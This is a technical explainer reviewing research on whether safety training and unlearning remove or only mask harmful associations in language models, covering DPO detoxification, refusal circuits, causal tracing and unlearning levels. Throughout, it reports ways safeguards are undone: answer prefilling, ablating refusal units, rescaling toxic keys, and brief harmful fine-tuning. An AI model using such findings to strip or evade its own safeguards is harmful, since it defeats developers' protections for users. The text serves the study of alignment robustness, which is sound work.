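# Can a language model's harmful answers to harmful prompts be edited away, or only hidden?

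## What is the difference between replacing a harmful answer and removing what produces it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on large amounts of books, websites and code, from which it learns grammar and facts, but also things they don't want it to repeat, from insults to technical detail that could help someone build a weapon. They can try to correct this afterwards in several ways. Safety training trains the model further so that it refuses harmful requests or answers them harmlessly. Model editing makes a small, targeted change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Unlearning aims to make the model behave as if it had never learned certain material. Any of these can stop a harmful answer from appearing in everyday use, but may leave in place what produced it, and the model's answers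 alone are often not enough to tell whether it is still there.

### Answers as probabilities

A model does not hold one answer to a prompt. It gives every possible answer y to a prompt x a probability, P(y|x), which reads "the probability of y given x". It works this out token by token, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of an answer of n tokens is therefore a product:

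P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on all the tokens before it. The opening words of an answer therefore change the probability of everything that follows.

Pre-training initially sets these probabilities. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The resulting base model continues text the way similar text usually continues. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and safety training is one use of it.

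Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusals are formulaic. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, the base model produced harmful output on 68.6% of the same instructions and the safety-trained version on none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 2.1%. These reductions are large, but they measure only a change in the models' outputs.

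### Three things that can go wrong

Here, a "harmful correspondence" means a model's tendency to assign high probability to harmful text after a given harmful prompt. The term covers at least three different things.

One kind of harmful answer is a toxic continuation of ordinary text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, a small early model from OpenAI, and 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text from language models. Such a prompt can be an unfinished everyday sentence that the model completes with an obscenity. It contains no request and is harmful only because of the completion it leads to.

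With hazardous factual knowledge, the harm lies in the information itself, so even a correct and polite answer to a question about a pathogen or a software exploit can be harmful. Researchers usually measure this knowledge with multiple-choice questions, as in WMDP, a benchmark on biological, chemical and cyber risks.

A model's willingness to carry out a harmful request is separate from its knowledge of how to do so. A model may refuse even though it has the knowledge, and a willing model that lacks the knowledge will comply by giving instructions that do not work.

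Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) found the first of these divisions in practice in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*. They had a training objective for unlearning dangerous knowledge, which pushes the model's internal state towards a random direction whenever it processes the material to forget. When they used it against toxicity, toxicity fell by only 2–3%. An objective they built for toxicity, which targets the directions that mark toxic text in several layers, reduced it by 6–24% across four open models of seven to eight billion parameters. Some of that gap may come from the care that went into the second objective, but the two problems probably don't share a single mechanism.

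A model's willingness to help also seems to have a separate mechanism. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests with the direction tied to refusing in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Their cosine similarity is 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so recognising harm and refusing to help are close to independent signals in that model. The results vary between model families, however. Refusal followed harm specifically in two of the four models compared, while in a third it followed moral content more broadly.

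Insults, willingness and knowledge need not be stored as pairs of harmful prompts and answers that an engineer could delete. A model can produce an insult after thousands of different sentence openings, most of which did not appear in its training data. Willingness is a general tendency to fulfil requests, whatever their content, including requests that nobody has written before. Even knowledge, the most likely of the three to be stored, can come from combining information from many documents. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a phone number. Even if every document containing the number is deleted, a model that has learned how phone numbers look might still generate it.

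### Two ways to make the same answer rare

The chain rule of probability shows how an answer can become rare while most of what produces it remains unchanged. Suppose a base model has a 0.7 probability of starting to comply with some harmful prompt, and a 0.9 probability of giving harmful content once it has started. If harmful content never follows any other opening, the probability of harmful output is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

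Suppose training cuts the first number to 0.01 but leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of harmful output falls to 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, one seventieth of what it was, and a tester who samples fifty answers will probably see no harmful ones.

Another intervention might leave the probability that the model begins to comply at 0.7 and cut the probability that it then gives harmful content to 0.01, so that harmful output has probability 0.007. You could hardly distinguish the two models by counting their harmful answers. Their harmless answers would look different, since the first model mostly refuses and the second often starts out helpfully and then delivers nothing dangerous. But if something gets both models past the opening, so that each has already begun to comply, the first gives harmful content nine times in ten and the second one time in a hundred.

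The figures are invented, but ordinary safety training resembles the first case, since Qi and colleagues found that it acts mostly on the start of an answer. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that this happens because the base model already continues a refusal confidently once it is under way, so training has little left to correct in the later tokens.

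Training can also suppress the unsafe text that comes after an answer's opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to give preferred answers a higher probability relative to rejected ones, and changes the order of the training. Averaged over three models, this suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

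Even so, a low second number does not prove that the material is gone, because a model could learn to stop midway, change the subject or produce nonsense whenever an answer turns dangerous, and still keep all the information it had.

### Masking and removal

Masking a harmful answer stops it from appearing under ordinary prompts, but what produces it remains in the weights and can still be triggered another way. Removal leaves the model no more able to produce or relearn the answer than a model that never learned it.

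The second definition needs a model to compare against, and the natural choice is one retrained from scratch on the same data without the unwanted material. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), describes this comparison using three output distributions: p₀ for the original model, p* for the ideal retrained model, and pᵤ for the model after unlearning. The goal is to bring pᵤ as close as possible to p* by some chosen measure of distance. The altered model should reveal as little of the unwanted material as the retrained one does, and be just as good at everything else.

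However, a model's outputs alone are not quite enough to show removal. Two models could give identical answers but differ in their weights, so that one recovers the old material after a few steps of fine-tuning while the other has to learn it from scratch. This is why the definition includes relearning, and why some tests of removal retrain the model slightly and check whether the material returns.

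Even a model that never saw the harmful material would fail a standard that required the harmful answer to have probability zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, it would score about 25% by guessing. Bogen and colleagues describe a clearer example, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the data include people's own photographs of the character. Removing particular documents and preventing a particular output are separate aims, and achieving one does not guarantee the other.

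The comparison with a retrained model is also difficult. Retraining a large model for every request is far too expensive, so researchers usually have to argue about p* without having it. Training also involves chance, and two runs on the same data can produce noticeably different models, so the reference is a range of models rather than a single one. Someone must also decide which data to leave out. The boundary is fairly clear for a named person's medical record, but material on "how to synthesise a toxic molecule" overlaps with ordinary chemistry. For willingness to comply, it is hard to say which documents to drop, because almost any text in which someone helps with a request contributes to it.

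Ren and colleagues sort methods by what their designers intend. They class both model editing and training that reverses the usual learning step as attempts at removal, and training a model to say "I don't know" as suppression. They add that many methods intended to remove may only suppress, so the intention behind a method is poor evidence of its result.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, sort by result instead, on three levels:

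- **Behavioural suppression**: the model stops giving the unwanted output under standard prompts, and the knowledge may persist in its parameters.
- **Representation-level attenuation**: the material has a weaker presence in the model's internal state, but partial recovery may still be possible.
- **True forgetting**: the model matches one trained from scratch without the material, both in what it outputs and in what its internal state contains.

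Suppression is masking, and true forgetting is a strict form of removal. Attenuation, the level between them, falls short of removal however much it weakens the knowledge, and it covers a wide range because the survey sets no threshold for how weak is weak enough. The scheme also links each level to how much access someone has to the model. Suppression can hold against people who only type ordinary prompts. Attenuation makes recovery harder for someone who also knows the model's design or can retrain it a little. Only true forgetting holds against someone who has the weights. Shankar and colleagues therefore treat suppression as adequate against verbatim copying of copyrighted text, but require true forgetting for hazardous knowledge. None of the families of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

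### Where in the network the difference lies

Most current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. For each token in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The layer's attention part adds information from other tokens, then its feed-forward part processes each token separately and adds the result. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with a vector for each token in the vocabulary to get the probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, a residual stream of 1,024 numbers per token, and 4,096 units in each feed-forward part.

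Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read these units that much later work on harmful associations relies on. Each unit i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. With x for the incoming state and N for the number of units, the layer adds

FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_Nv_N, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The dot product x · kᵢ measures how well the state matches the key. The function f turns this match into an activation, which scales the value vᵢ that the unit adds. A common choice for f replaces every negative number with zero. With that choice, if a layer had three units with matches of 2, 0.5 and −1, it would add 2v₁ + 0.5v₂, and the third unit would add nothing.

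A value vector makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Lee and colleagues calculate that adding mᵢvᵢ to the state multiplies the score of a token with vocabulary vector e by exp(e · mᵢvᵢ), before the model rescales all the scores to sum to one. The score rises if the dot product is positive and falls if it is negative. The calculation leaves out whatever later layers do with the state.

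The formula is simplified in other ways too. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a version with constant bias terms. Many newer models also have gated units, whose activation is the product of two signals, a "gate" and an "up" signal (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). Such a unit has in effect two keys but still one value, because it adds its activation times one fixed vector (Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026).

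The measurements of Geva and colleagues mostly count against reading "memory" as a set of stored pairs. In a 16-layer model, they sampled 160 keys and had graduate students look at the 25 text snippets that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as a shared last word or, in higher layers, a topic like television shows. Units therefore do respond to definite patterns, but they seldom determine a layer's output alone. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer, and in at least 68% of the test inputs the layer's top-ranked next token was not the top-ranked token of any single unit. When a unit's top token did match the layer's, the token was often a very common word or the input was very short, so single units may well store a few frequent patterns.

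Later work is consistent with this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about a hundred units, a tiny share of the network but far more than one, to control a model's behaviour on a grammar benchmark. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that they usually had to change many units before a model got a fact wrong, although those units mostly represented concepts related to the fact. No one has shown that harmful associations are spread out in exactly the same way, but they pass through the same layers.

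A harmful answer can disappear because x changes or because vᵢ does. Training might shift x slightly in earlier layers, so that x · kᵢ drops below zero and a unit that used to promote an obscenity stays inactive. This only masks the unit's contribution, because the value vector is still in the weights and anything that moves x back will activate the unit again. Overwriting vᵢ removes that contribution, but other units may promote the same word, and the unit may also serve other purposes. Shone and Dunlap found a unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. Erasing its value vector to hide the tool would also weaken the model's recall of the evangelist.

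## How does a pre-trained model come to link harmful prompts to harmful answers?

### What next-token prediction rewards

Nothing in pre-training distinguishes harmful text from any other text. For each token, the model incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a sentence opening appears ten times in the training text and an insult follows it seven times. If p is the probability of the insult, the ten losses add up to −7 log p − 3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. In general, the loss is lowest when, for every context x and next token w,

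P(w|x) = count(x followed by w) / count(x)

A model that reached this minimum would continue each context harmfully exactly as often as its training text does.

In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) measured how closely real models match the next-token frequencies in their training text. He used Pythia, a family of open models with public training text, and a sample of contexts balanced by length and frequency. The model matched the frequencies almost perfectly for 20% of the contexts, typically common templates and code with only one possible continuation. When a context had occurred only once or twice, the model often spread its probability over many tokens instead of memorising the one that followed. Izzo did not study harmful text specifically, but the training objective is the same for all text.

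Web text contains many harmful examples. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Omni to classify three million pages from three common training corpora. Pages that promote harm, as opposed to discussing it, made up 4.1% of Common Crawl, a broad crawl of the web, and 3.9% of FineWeb and 2.1% of C4, which are both filtered. These shares are approximate because the classifier makes errors. On 491 pages that experts had labelled, it found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic.

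A few percent is enough to create a strong link, because the formula depends only on what follows a given context, and abuse tends to follow abuse. Mendu and colleagues cut 10,376 web snippets at the point where a toxic continuation seemed most likely and had six base models continue them. When the opening was toxic, the result was toxic 76% of the time, compared with 9.6% after safe openings. The 76% figure probably overstates the models' contribution, since the classifier judged the opening and the continuation together.

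### Prompts the model has never seen

The formula is undefined for a prompt that never occurs in the training text, because both counts are zero. Most long prompts never occur there, and even strings of twenty tokens seldom recur in a large corpus, so the model has to rely on what it learned from other text.

A pre-trained model can give a hostile continuation to a hostile sentence that nobody has written before because it uses the same weights for every context. A training update that makes an insult more likely after one sentence also changes the calculation for others. If a new prompt produces an internal state similar to that sentence's, it activates many of the same key vectors, and the layers add many of the same value vectors.

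Izzo's results fit this account. The model often gave a sizeable probability to the right continuation of sequences that were too rare to memorise but followed a familiar format, such as error traces from computer programs. When related text did not make the continuation predictable, the probability stayed near zero. By the same reasoning, a model should generalise the tone of an insult or the habit of answering questions more easily than an obscure technical detail that appears in a single document.

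### Does memorised text explain toxic output?

Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for memorised toxicity in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They chose 1,298 prompts that looked innocuous to a toxicity classifier but tended to draw toxic continuations. They then used causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model:

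1. Run the prompt normally and record the internal state at every layer and token.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the phrase that the classifier rated most toxic.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original state at one place in the network.

The indirect effect of that place is the probability of the toxic next word in the third run minus its probability in the second. A large effect means restoring this state alone brings back much of the toxic answer.

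For most prompts, the effect was strongest in the first six feed-forward layers. Das and colleagues took this as evidence that those layers store toxic memories, but they did not check whether the continuations appeared in the training text. Early layers also process the noisy phrase, so restoring them may only repair how the model processes that phrase. The method is also coarse. In the example they plot, they restored ten feed-forward layers at a time.

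They then edited the model with MEMIT, a method that changes feed-forward weights so that chosen keys produce new values. Editing several randomly chosen layers to produce a stock refusal cut toxic output from 62.86% to 28.61%, while the same edit in the layers identified by tracing cut it only to 53.42%. If tracing had found where the toxicity was stored, editing those layers should have worked best. Some of the reduction from the random edits came from damage to the model. After those edits, one continuation just repeated the words "provocative prompts", and GPT-3.5 rated the text as less coherent.

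Tracing was more useful when the researchers lowered the probability of the toxic word without supplying a replacement. On 100 prompts, lowering it in the traced layers left 22.25% of outputs toxic, compared with 31.27% when they supplied a replacement in the same layers, and the text was more coherent. Lowering it in random early layers left slightly fewer outputs toxic, 19.41%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting the prompts. Tracing therefore helped limit the damage, but the traced layers were not the only place where an edit could work.

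### The same model can also refuse

Training text also contains people declining requests, so a base model learns to continue refusals. Qi and colleagues showed this by fixing the first words of the answer and letting the base model write the rest. When the answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from well over half to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and 1.0% for Gemma-7B. "I apologize" alone lowered both rates to about 14%. No weights changed, so the same model could already produce both the harmful and the harmless continuation.

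Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests. Newer ones may have learned to do so from chatbot transcripts on the web, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia 12B also refuses some requests and its training text predates ChatGPT. A commenter under *base llms refuse too*, an online research report from 2024, found that Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests, though it also often produced nonsense. When the prompt began with a description of a helpful and polite assistant, it refused every harmful request, but many of these refusals looked more like incompetence than objection.

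In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce such refusals. Llama-3-8B refused 48.04% of a set of harmful queries, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 35.15% and Mistral-7B refused 15.63%. The paper describes all three as base models, but its appendix shows that the Mistral model had already been instruction-trained, so only the Llama and Qwen figures are evidence about base models.

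Their method searches for a refusal circuit, a small set of feed-forward units that is enough to produce refusals. It gives every unit a mask of 1 or 0, where a unit is one row of a feed-forward weight matrix. Units with a 1 form the circuit and the others form the rest. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the masks, to minimise

L = L_refuse(circuit) + L_comply(rest) + 0.05 × S

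The first term is low if the circuit alone gives a high probability to refusals. The second is low if the model without the circuit gives a high probability to harmful answers. S is the sum of the average mask values in each matrix, so it penalises large circuits. A mask that is always 1 or 0 can't change gradually, so the method stores an adjustable number for each mask and rounds it to 1 or 0 whenever the model runs. Yu and colleagues used 100 prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and stopped after 50 updates.

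The resulting circuits held less than 1% of the parameters. With every other feed-forward unit switched off, the models refused all the harmful test queries, and with only the circuit switched off, they refused none. However, the search covered only feed-forward units and left all the attention parts running, so the refusals did not come from less than 1% of the parameters alone. Yu and colleagues also report no test of the isolated circuits on harmless prompts, so the perfect score does not rule out that the models were refusing everything.

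Their ablation test, which switches units off in the otherwise intact model, is more informative because it includes a control. They used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to compare removing the circuit with removing the same number of randomly chosen units from each matrix.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Circuit off | Random units off |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals | 55.35% | 0.00% | 37.74% |
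| | Harmful answers | 48.43% | 91.19% | 49.06% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusals | 61.01% | 0.63% | 22.64% |
| | Harmful answers | 32.70% | 88.68% | 64.15% |
| Mistral-7B (instruction-trained) | Refusals | 35.85% | 0.63% | 42.14% |
| | Harmful answers | 42.14% | 88.05% | 35.22% |

The circuit matters more than a random set of units. But in Qwen, removing random units accounted for more than half of the rise in harmful answers, so refusal in that model may be easy to damage almost anywhere. The control also used only one random set of units per model.

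The circuit is not unique either. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search from scratch on the same version of Llama, pairs of circuits shared on average 26% of their combined units. Two random sets of this size would share about half a percent, so the circuits have a common core, but many of their other units seem to be interchangeable.

They also followed the circuit through safety training, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% at the start to 78% after 20 checkpoints, and the later circuits overlapped by about 60% with the base model's. Safety training therefore seems to build on existing refusal machinery while changing which units belong to it. Some of the drift may come from the search itself, given how much independent searches differ.

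### Following a harmful prompt through the layers

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, traced the harmful side with causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. They paired each harmful prompt with a harmless twin, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and one on making a book. For each pair, they:

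1. ran both prompts and recorded the probabilities of the next token, P_harmful and P_harmless;
2. ran the harmful prompt again with one component's activations replaced by those from the harmless run, which gave new probabilities P*;
3. calculated the indirect effect, IE = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P* − P_harmless|.

The vertical bars stand for a distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens. If the outputs for the two prompts start 1.2 apart and the replacement reduces this to 0.9, the component has an indirect effect of 0.3. A negative effect means the replacement moved the output further from the harmless one.

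Across six Qwen and Llama models, the effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last. In the late layers, it came mainly from the feed-forward parts, reaching about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Attention had little effect, apart from a strong negative one in the first layer.

Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that early layers detect that a prompt is harmful, late feed-forward layers turn this into a signal, and a sparse set of neurons in the final layer acts as a gate that controls whether the harmful answer appears. The late feed-forward effect is the best supported of these claims. They infer the early stage largely from the negative effect of the first attention layer, and the gate from the negative effect in the last layer, but a negative effect could also mean that the replacement disrupted the calculation. When they replaced small groups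 of neurons, the effects were around 0.0001, and most models had no significant peak in any layer. These results fit many small contributions at least as well as a sparse gate.

Ganguli and Moraffah write that they replaced every hidden state in a layer, but their layer results don't fit that description. If they had done this, everything after that layer would be identical to the harmless run, so the effect would be at its maximum in every layer and could never be negative. Either they replaced less, perhaps only what the layer adds to the residual stream, or the tokens of the two prompts did not line up.

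It is also unclear how much of the effect concerns harm, because a bomb and a book differ in topic as well as danger, and the measure covers only the next token. In the worked example, replacing layer 22 changed the most likely next token after the bomb prompt from "calor" to "shelter", and neither word begins a refusal or a set of instructions.

### What mediation analysis can establish

Mediation analysis does establish something that a correlation cannot, namely that changing a particular component changes the output for these prompts. But the size of the effect also depends on the rest of the network. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that replacing a component in the original run, as Ganguli and Moraffah did, measures

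NIE = PIE + INT

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the measured total. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the component's effect when it takes its original value and everything else comes from the comparison run. INT is the interaction between the component and the rest of the model.

Suppose either of two units can produce a harmful answer on its own. Switching off one changes nothing because the other still works, so the first unit's NIE is 0. Switching on only the first unit produces the answer, so its PIE is 1 and its INT must be −1. A search that ranks units by NIE would miss both. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, where backup components had little measured effect until the main ones were disabled.

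Interactions can grow as the two prompts become less alike. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, ranking GPT-2's components by NIE or by PIE gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in one larger model. This is a reason to be cautious with pairs like bomb and book.

The two tracing studies may point to different layers partly because they measured different effects. Das and colleagues restored a state in a corrupted run, which corresponds to PIE, while Ganguli and Moraffah removed one from an intact run, which corresponds to NIE. They also studied different models and kinds of harm, so finding early layers in one study and late layers in the other doesn't necessarily mean the results conflict. Neither measurement shows that a layer stores the harmful answer or is the best place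 to edit.

### What an edit has to change

Some value vectors in GPT-2 strongly promote toxic words, and a small share of weights may matter disproportionately for harmful compliance. But the tracing studies did not find a single stored answer that an edit could overwrite, and changing a few vectors or weights can leave other routes to a harmful answer. Das and colleagues did not test whether their edits carried over to new prompts.

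However, an editor often doesn't have to create a harmless response, because the base model already has one. Yu and colleagues used this by restricting safety training to the refusal circuit. Averaged over four training runs of Llama-3-8B, this reduced the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from about 50% to 5.5%. Training the same number of random units reduced it to 20.3%, so targeting the circuit worked better but wasn't necessary for a large reduction.

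Because a pre-trained model has already learned to refuse, later training can also mask harmful answers easily, just by making the model more likely to begin a refusal. Filtering the pre-training data could keep the link between harmful prompts and harmful answers from becoming as strong, but any later method starts with a model that has already learned both responses.

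## Does ordinary safety training remove the harmful association?

In the models researchers have examined closely, ordinary safety training makes harmful answers much rarer but leaves most of what produces them in place. Lee and colleagues published the first detailed evidence in January 2024. They trained GPT-2 medium to avoid toxic text and compared its weights and activations before and after. Later work has corrected part of their explanation. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but their main observation about the weights also holds in larger models.

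### Finding toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. They used 561,808 online comments labeled for toxicity, averaged the last layer's residual stream over each comment, and fitted a vector w that separates toxic comments from the rest. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

An accurate probe shows that toxic text can be detected from the model's state, but not that the model uses this information when it writes. The researchers therefore searched the feed-forward layers for value vectors that point in nearly the same direction as w, and looked at which words these vectors promote. Several promote obscenities, another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", so the vectors seem to cover different kinds of abuse.

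To test whether the vectors contribute to toxic output, the researchers subtracted one at a time from the model's final state while it continued the 1,199 toxic prompts. They scored the results with Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Subtracting a single value vector from layer 19 lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe vector lowered it to 0.245. Both subtractions made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

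### What DPO changed

They then trained the model with DPO. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, DPO minimises

L = −log σ(β × [log(P(y₊|x) / P_ref(y₊|x)) − log(P(y₋|x) / P_ref(y₋|x))])

P is the model in training, and P_ref is a frozen copy of the original. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β scales the comparison. At the start P equals P_ref, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63.

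The loss depends only on the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Any change to the weights that shifts those probabilities in the right direction will lower the loss, even if it doesn't alter whatever produces the rejected answer.

Lee and colleagues built the training data using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The preferred answer was GPT-2's own continuation, and the rejected answer was one the same model produced when they used the probe to push it towards toxic text. They made 24,576 pairs, but the model stopped improving after about 6,000. Training lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

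Individual predictions changed less than these averages suggest. Given the prompt "You are such a piece of", the original model's most likely next word was an obscenity. After DPO, the most likely word was "work", but the obscenity still ranked third.

Safety training barely changed the weights. All of them, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original versions. But the toxic vectors' average activations on the toxic prompts dropped.

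A unit fires when the incoming state x matches its key. The keys had not changed, so the states must have. Lee and colleagues compared the states just before the feed-forward part of layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic vectors. DPO had shifted these states in a consistent direction across prompts, out of the region where that vector fires. They call this shift an offset.

The offset came from tiny changes to value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these changes pointed in the opposite direction to the offset. They still produced it because GPT-2's activation function turns negative matches into small negative numbers rather than zero. A match of −2, for example, gives an activation of about −0.05. If training changes that unit's value vector by Δv, the unit's contribution changes by −0.05 × Δv, which points in the opposite direction to Δv. Most units are nearly inactive in this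 way at any moment, and their small contributions together are enough to move the state.

Finally, the researchers took the seven units whose value vectors best matched the probe and multiplied their keys by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, close to its level before DPO, and perplexity stayed the same.

This is good evidence that the toxic value vectors still work, but weaker evidence that DPO reduced toxicity by keeping them inactive. Multiplying a key by ten makes every positive match ten times as large without enlarging the region where the match is positive, so the unit fires no more often but its output is much larger when it does. A model that had become less toxic in some other way might react just as strongly. The comparison also lacks the original GPT-2 with the same seven keys scaled up, which might have scored well above 0.453.

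### The effect is spread over most of the network

If DPO worked mainly by reducing the activations of the toxic vectors, then making the same reductions in the original model should make it nearly as harmless as the trained one. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-2 medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They trained each model with DPO on the same 24,576 pairs, then recorded the average activation of every unit. In each original model, they picked the 256 units whose value vectors best matched a toxicity probe and set their activations to the trained model's averages.

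This reproduced only 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier, Detoxify, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Model | Original | 256 toxic units changed | Four groups changed | After DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
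| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how far each unit pushes the model's state along the toxic direction, before and after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of units pushed less towards toxicity afterwards, and the others pushed more. These opposing changes partly cancel, leaving a net drop in toxicity.

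They sorted the units that pushed less into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training:

- **Towards, positive**: the activation falls, so the unit adds less toxicity. These are the units in the original explanation.
- **Towards, negative**: the activation falls further below zero, so the unit subtracts more toxicity.
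- **Away, positive**: the activation rises, so the unit counteracts toxicity more strongly.
- **Away, negative**: a negative activation reverses the value vector, so the unit had been adding a little toxicity. Its activation rises towards zero and it adds less.

Setting all four groups of units to their post-DPO activations lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. In GPT-2, about half of the units in these groups point away from toxicity and have negative activations. Changing only the units that point towards toxicity and have positive activations lowered the toxicity score to 0.407. Also changing the larger group, which points away from toxicity, lowered it to 0.216, almost the same as DPO.

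The match with DPO is less impressive than it looks, because the four groups were selected in a way that partly guarantees it. They contain every unit whose push towards toxicity fell and none whose push rose, which also helps explain how the result could beat DPO. The groups make up more than half of the feed-forward units, too many to locate toxicity in any useful sense. They also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, many units counted as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

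Their correction is that DPO slightly shifts the balance of the whole network, and the few units that promote obscenities play a minor part in that shift. The observation about the weights still holds, because in all four models the value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their original versions.

Small changes can also shift the balance. Without changing any weights, Yang and colleagues adjusted the activations of 55% of the units by about 1% each, in the direction that reduces toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, but made them somewhat less accurate on ordinary text. Applying only the changes that increase toxicity to the original models made all four more toxic. The researchers conclude that DPO masks toxicity only thinly, and that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might bring it back.

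Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, measured how much toxicity returns after further fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2 medium with DPO on the same kind of pairs, which cut its toxicity score from 0.513 to 0.224. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples then raised the score to 0.357, undoing nearly half of the reduction. Some of that increase could be new learning, because even a model that had never seen toxic text would learn something from ten examples. The experiment did not include such a model for comparison.

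They also tried removing the average direction in which DPO had shifted the model's state at each layer. If DPO reduced toxicity mainly through one consistent offset per layer, this should have restored most of the toxicity. It restored about a third in GPT-2 and almost none in Gemma-2B, where the score rose from 0.244 to 0.248. These results fit many different small shifts better than a single offset, particularly in Gemma-2B, the newer model.

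### Most of the change comes at the start of an answer

Toxic completions are short, and a model can avoid them by choosing a different word. Harmful requests call for long answers, so it also matters how far into the answer the effect of training reaches. Qi and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

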